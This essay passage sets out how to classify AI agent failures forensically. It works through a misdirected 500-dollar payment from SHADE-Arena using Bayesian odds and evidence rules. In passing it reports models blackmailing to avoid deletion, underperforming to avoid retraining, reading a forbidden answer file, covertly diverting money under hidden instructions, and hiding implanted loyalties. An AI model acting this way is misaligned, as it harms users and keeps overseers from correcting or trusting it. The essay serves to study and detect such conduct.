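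### Did the goal come from training?

Even when the evidence points to a wrong goal, the prompt may have pushed the model towards that goal within a single run. In one study, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when threatened with deletion. Much of what looked like a settled motive came from a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. When researchers removed that line, the rate fell to 18%.

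To attribute a goal to training, an investigator would ideally change the training and keep the test the same. Anthropic came close to this when it added alignment exercises to the training of a version of Mythos 5 and found that the model's reasoning was less biased. This is evidence that training can reduce the bias, but it doesn't show that earlier training caused it.

Developers can also test saved versions of the model from earlier in training to see when the behaviour appeared, and search the training tasks for ones that rewarded it. Both are worth doing, although Anthropic ran equivalent checks on Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Failing to find such tasks is only weak evidence against a wrong goal, because a model can learn one from thousands of tasks that each look harmless.

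An explanation of a failure's origin should also lead to predictions. One guess from Redwood Research is that agents stop early because training penalised long answers or cut them off when they ran out of space. Claude Opus 4.5 often finished just before its space ran out. But Opus 4.6 can hold about a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Simply avoiding the limit therefore doesn't explain when Opus 4.6 stops, though a habit formed under tighter limits might.

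In the database story, the developer could search the training environments for any that contained two databases, only one of which the agent was supposed to delete. If there were none, nothing in training distinguished "delete the test database" from "delete every database". The developer could then retrain a copy of the agent with such environments. If the copy left the live database alone, that would be close to proof that the gap in training caused the wrong goal. An outside investigator can't do any of this without the developer's help, and can at most report a wrong goal of unknown origin.

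## One failure classified from start to finish

The misdirected repayment in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* is simple enough to take through the whole procedure. A user asks an agent to repay a friend, Jack, 500 dollars, and the agent sends the money to an address containing "thompsom" instead of "thompson". The log has a single payment, which went through without an error.

The task comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that pair an ordinary job with a hidden harmful one. The essay proposes writing a forensic report on each of the two versions. Good reports would convince an outside judge, such as another language model, that the agent with secret instructions is guilty and the other is not.

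We can call the guilty agent the *diverting agent* and the other the *misled agent*. The misled agent did the job normally, and the researchers then altered the spelling in its record, so it appears to have received a wrong address and paid it in good faith. They admit that this is a hacky way to build the case, but it guarantees that the agent is innocent. In a hypothetical third version, a *misreading agent* has the correct address but copies it wrongly.

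### Six questions about three agents

| Question | Diverting agent | Misled agent | Misreading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user intend? | Jack gets 500 dollars | Jack gets 500 dollars | Jack gets 500 dollars |
| Where did the run depart from that? | At the payment, with an address from the hidden instructions | At the payment, with an address from the record it read | At the payment, with an address that first appears in its own text |
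| Wrong target or missed target? | Neither, since it paid the account it aimed at | Wrong target | Wrong target |
| By what route? | As planned | As planned | As planned |
| Under what belief? | No mistake about whose account it was | That the account was Jack's, as the record indicated | That the account was Jack's, although the record showed another address |
| What would a competent agent have done? | Paid Jack | Probably the same | Copied the address correctly |
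| Class | Wrong goal | Environment surprise | Capability error |

The intended outcome and the route are the same for all three agents, so neither helps tell the agents apart. The payment is the critical step each time, because the agent could still have corrected the address before then. The agents differ in where the wrong spelling came from.

The legal label separates the diverting agent from the other two, but it groups the misled and misreading agents, which need different fixes. The label also depends on whose perspective we take. From the user's perspective, all three payments missed their target, much as Rose's shot did from Rosahl's.

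Two entries in the table are open to question. The misled agent's payment is an environment surprise only if nothing else could have alerted the agent. If the app displayed a stranger's name next to the address, or showed that the user had paid Jack before at a different address, a competent agent would probably have asked before sending 500 dollars. The diverting agent has a wrong goal, but it got that goal from its instructions, not by misgeneralizing. Training is at fault only to the extent that it left the agent willing to follow those instructions.

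The best evidence is the text the agent received. If the correct spelling appears nowhere in it, the agent was misled. If it contains the correct spelling and an instruction to pay the other address, the agent diverted the money. If it contains only the correct spelling, the agent either misread the address or diverted the money for a reason nobody wrote down, such as a goal it learned in training.

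Unfortunately, this text is easy to lose. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The full text presented to the model ranks second, after the contents of the chips' memory, and is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. The payment record will last for years, but it is identical in all three versions. The user's contact list will probably survive too, though someone may have corrected it since.

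### Odds from three tests

Suppose the investigator has a saved copy of the contact list the agent read, and it gives Jack's correct address. The operator refuses to disclose the agent's standing instructions or its reasoning, but allows reruns. The essay suggests practising under roughly these conditions. The correct address rules out the misled agent of the original challenge, so the investigator wants to know whether this agent diverted the money or misread the address.

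Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence. Let $D$ be the claim that the agent diverted the money, $M$ the claim that it misread the address, and $E$ the test results. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid M)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, how likely diversion was compared with misreading before any tests. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, how much more probable the results are if the agent diverted the money than if it misread. Their product is the *posterior odds*.

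The numbers in this example are invented. The investigator starts with prior odds of 1 to 50 and runs three tests in which all payments go to dummy accounts. The probabilities in each row are conditional on the results in the rows above.

| Result | Invented probability if it diverted | Invented probability if it misread | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty fresh copies, shown only the contact list and asked for Jack's address, all get it right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
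| In 20 reruns of the whole task, the agent pays the lookalike at least 15 times | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 |
| After the investigator gives Jack a completely different address, the agent pays it correctly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reading test is weak because an agent that made a single slip would also pass it. The reruns are much stronger evidence, since an agent that can read the address should seldom get the same letter wrong fifteen times. The third test's result only halves the odds of diversion, because an agent that relied on the resemblance might give up without it. The essay likewise advises changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the experiment would have worked had the hypothesis been true. The investigator could check whether the third test would work by trying it on an agent known to divert payments.

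Multiplying the three ratios gives 22.5. With prior odds of 1 to 50, the posterior odds are 22.5 to 50, or 0.45, which is a 31% probability that the agent diverted the money. A second investigator might accept the same ratios but start from prior odds of 1 to 5, perhaps because the same agent has sent money astray before. The posterior odds would then be 4.5, which is a probability of 82%.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, deals with this by dividing the work. The expert reports how strongly the observations support one account over the other, and the court, which has heard all the evidence, decides which account is true. On the Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio in the tens means that the observations are "more probable" under the first account, not that the first account is more likely to be true. Lawyers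 call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy, and an investigator would commit it by writing that the agent was 22 times as likely to have diverted the money as to have misread the address. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 50 for diversion over misreading should still consider misreading more likely.

The ratio of 22.5 also compares only two explanations. When a suspect says nothing, the Regulator allows an expert to construct an alternative account for them, but warns that a bare denial ("he did not do it") may make the evidence look stronger than it is. Agents also need someone to construct a specific alternative for them. For example, the confidential instructions might contain the misspelt address by honest mistake, and the agent might have preferred it to the one in the contact list. That could easily produce all three results, so the tests hardly distinguish it from diversion.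 Reading the instructions would do more to distinguish them than any number of reruns.

Measuring real likelihood ratios would require agents whose motives are known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they don't confess to when asked. An investigator could run a test on models like these and on ordinary ones, then divide the rate of positive results among the implanted models by the rate among the ordinary ones. The ratio might not apply to payments, or to motives that nobody implanted, but it would be better than a guess. Until such figures exist, it seems right to follow the Regulator's advice that experts without data should choose a phrase from the verbal scale, state that it rests on experience alone, and not work backwards from the phrase to a number.

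### Why related tests must not be multiplied

Suppose the investigator rewords the user's request, reruns the task another 20 times, and again sees the agent pay the lookalike. This result may not justify multiplying by 30 a second time, which would raise the first investigator's odds from 0.45 to 13.5 and the probability of diversion from 31% to 93%.

But if something about the layout of the contact list makes the agent misread this address, it will misread it however the user phrases the request. Having seen the first result $E_1$, one should expect the second, $E_2$, on either account. The correct calculation is

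$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid D)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid M)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid M)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid D, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid M, E_1)}.$$

If the two probabilities in the last fraction are 0.95 and 0.9 (also invented), their ratio is about 1.06, and the second set of reruns raises the probability of diversion from 31% to 32%.

This mistake featured in the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury convicted of murdering her two baby sons. The Court of Appeal later quashed her conviction. An expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. As The Open University explains, he had multiplied 1 in 8,543, his figure for a single death, by itself, which is valid only if the deaths were independent. There was little reason to assume that, because brothers share genes and a home. Significance's *Statistics in court* quotes an everyday example from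 the statistician Colin Aitken, in which someone multiplies the frequency of beards by the frequency of moustaches, even though men with one are more likely to have the other.

Much of the evidence about an agent is related in this way. In one experiment by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2 Thinking had to work out a secret number from unreliable hints, but it often found and read the file containing the number. When questioned at the end of its own run, it called this legitimate 80% of the time. When the researchers presented the run from outside and asked about it, the model never called it legitimate. Asking ten questions at the end of one run would therefore mostly record the same bias ten times. The essay recommends collecting lines of evidence that can't all go wrong for the same reason. For the payment, that could mean combining the reruns with a check on who owns the lookalike account, since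 a quirk in how the agent reads text can't affect the app's records.

### What to record under doubt

Investigators are often still unsure how to classify a failure after running every test they can, so they need a rule for what to record. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used two opposite rules at different stages of a search for *scheming*, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in posts on the social network X. A cheap language model first screened about 3.4 million posts, with the instruction "When in doubt, rate it higher", and passed 183,420 of them. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. If it was unclear whether a post showed scheming or a mundane error, this model had to "default to mundane error". It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, the level at which an innocent explanation is less plausible than a sinister one.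 Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

The strict second rule makes sense for screenshots from strangers, whose stories nobody can check. The essay's ten innocent explanations also support it, but they come from a selection of striking cases, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour turns out to be innocent. False alarms also do lasting harm. The essay warns that sensational stories about AI make it harder for people to believe a true one.

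However, the same rule would discard the diverting agent, because a screenshot of its payment would probably score 3, the level for behaviour that "could easily be a mundane error". The rule would also exclude any other harmful act that looks like a slip. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also expect the innocent explanation to become less plausible for some behaviour as models become more capable. This would apply to an agent that gave twenty correct readings out of twenty, at least if the error kept recurring.

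The dispute over o3's underperformance on a maths test shows how a default explanation can hide a real effect. Aditya and Gerson blamed confusion because the behaviour largely vanished once they made the task less confusing. The commenter who disagreed then posted further results from the earlier study. In many variants without the sentence that might have confused the model, o3 still underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead to retraining. It did not underperform to a statistically significant degree when the consequences were unrelated to either. One of the researchers accepted that this answered their objection. The commenter claimed only that *some* of the behaviour came from the model's interest in deployment, but argued that an investigation that stopped at confusion would have missed it. Both sides agreed that concluding a model is confused requires as much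 caution as concluding it is misaligned.

When an investigator can rerun a single case, "undetermined" is a better default than either explanation. An investigator who writes "ordinary error" because nobody could prove otherwise is reporting something nobody established, and readers who see several such reports will take them as evidence that agents are harmless. Shaffer Shane and colleagues needed a default partly because their classifier had to score every post, but an investigator can leave a case unclassified.

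Leaving it open need not delay precautions. Let $p$ be the probability of diversion, $L$ the loss from trusting a diverting agent, and $F$ the cost of restricting an innocent one. Restricting the agent is worthwhile if $pL > (1-p)F$, that is, if

$$p > \frac{F}{F + L}.$$

If the loss would be 20 times the cost (also an invented figure), the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A 31% chance of diversion is far too low for a finding of guilt, but more than enough to justify having the user confirm every payee.

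Undetermined cases also need to be recorded. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a deliberately low threshold for reporting misbehaviour, so that the record includes possible warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. One payment to a lookalike address is ambiguous, but a second payment to the same stranger, from a different user's account, would be very hard to explain as a misreading. Investigators will miss the connection if the first case was filed as a typing error.

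### The written verdict

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest grading each claim in a report separately, according to what the investigator could access. Their null hypothesis is that a properly functioning model caused the harm without any attack. Nobody has yet tested their scheme on a body of real investigations, but separate grades suit the payment case, where the event is certain and the motive isn't. *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) criticises forensic conclusions that claim certainty because the examiner judges every alternative impossible. A verdict should therefore name at least one rival explanation that the evidence has not excluded. A verdict on the agent with confidential instructions might read as follows.

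| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent paid 500 dollars to an address one letter away from the friend's. High confidence, from the payment record. |
| Information available | The contact list it read had the correct address. High confidence, from the saved copy. |
| Class | Undetermined between capability error (misreading) and wrong goal (diversion). Low confidence in either. |
| Strength of the tests | The results are more probable if the agent diverted the money than if it misread. This rests on the investigator's own estimates. |
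| Rival explanation | The standing instructions contain the misspelt address by mistake. The tests do not exclude this. |
| Missing evidence | The standing instructions, the reasoning before the payment, and the owner of the lookalike account. |
| What would change the class | An instruction to pay the lookalike would make it a wrong goal. An innocent misspelling would make it a capability error if a competent agent would have noticed the two spellings, and otherwise an environment surprise. |
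| Until then | The user confirms every payee. |

A second investigator should check the case without seeing this table. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a review more valuable as a test of consistency if the reviewer doesn't know the first opinion. The second investigator would receive the saved input, the tool calls, the payment record and the same access to reruns. Before running a test, they would write down how probable each result is under each explanation, because a result can easily seem predictable once it is known.

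The second investigator should not learn whether the agent has failed before. The Regulator lists previous convictions among the information an expert should not see, because it can bias how they interpret the tests. The agent's history is still relevant to the prior odds, so somebody else should set those and later combine them with the second investigator's ratios. If the two investigators disagree, they can compare their estimates row by row and look for the test on which they differ. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake about how often agents misread addresses.

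To help with that problem, someone who knows the answers could mix records of the essay's original two agents, one diverting and one misled, into the second investigator's real cases without saying which are which. An investigator who finds the misled agent guilty is too ready to see bad motives, and one who repeatedly clears the diverting agent would probably miss a real diversion.
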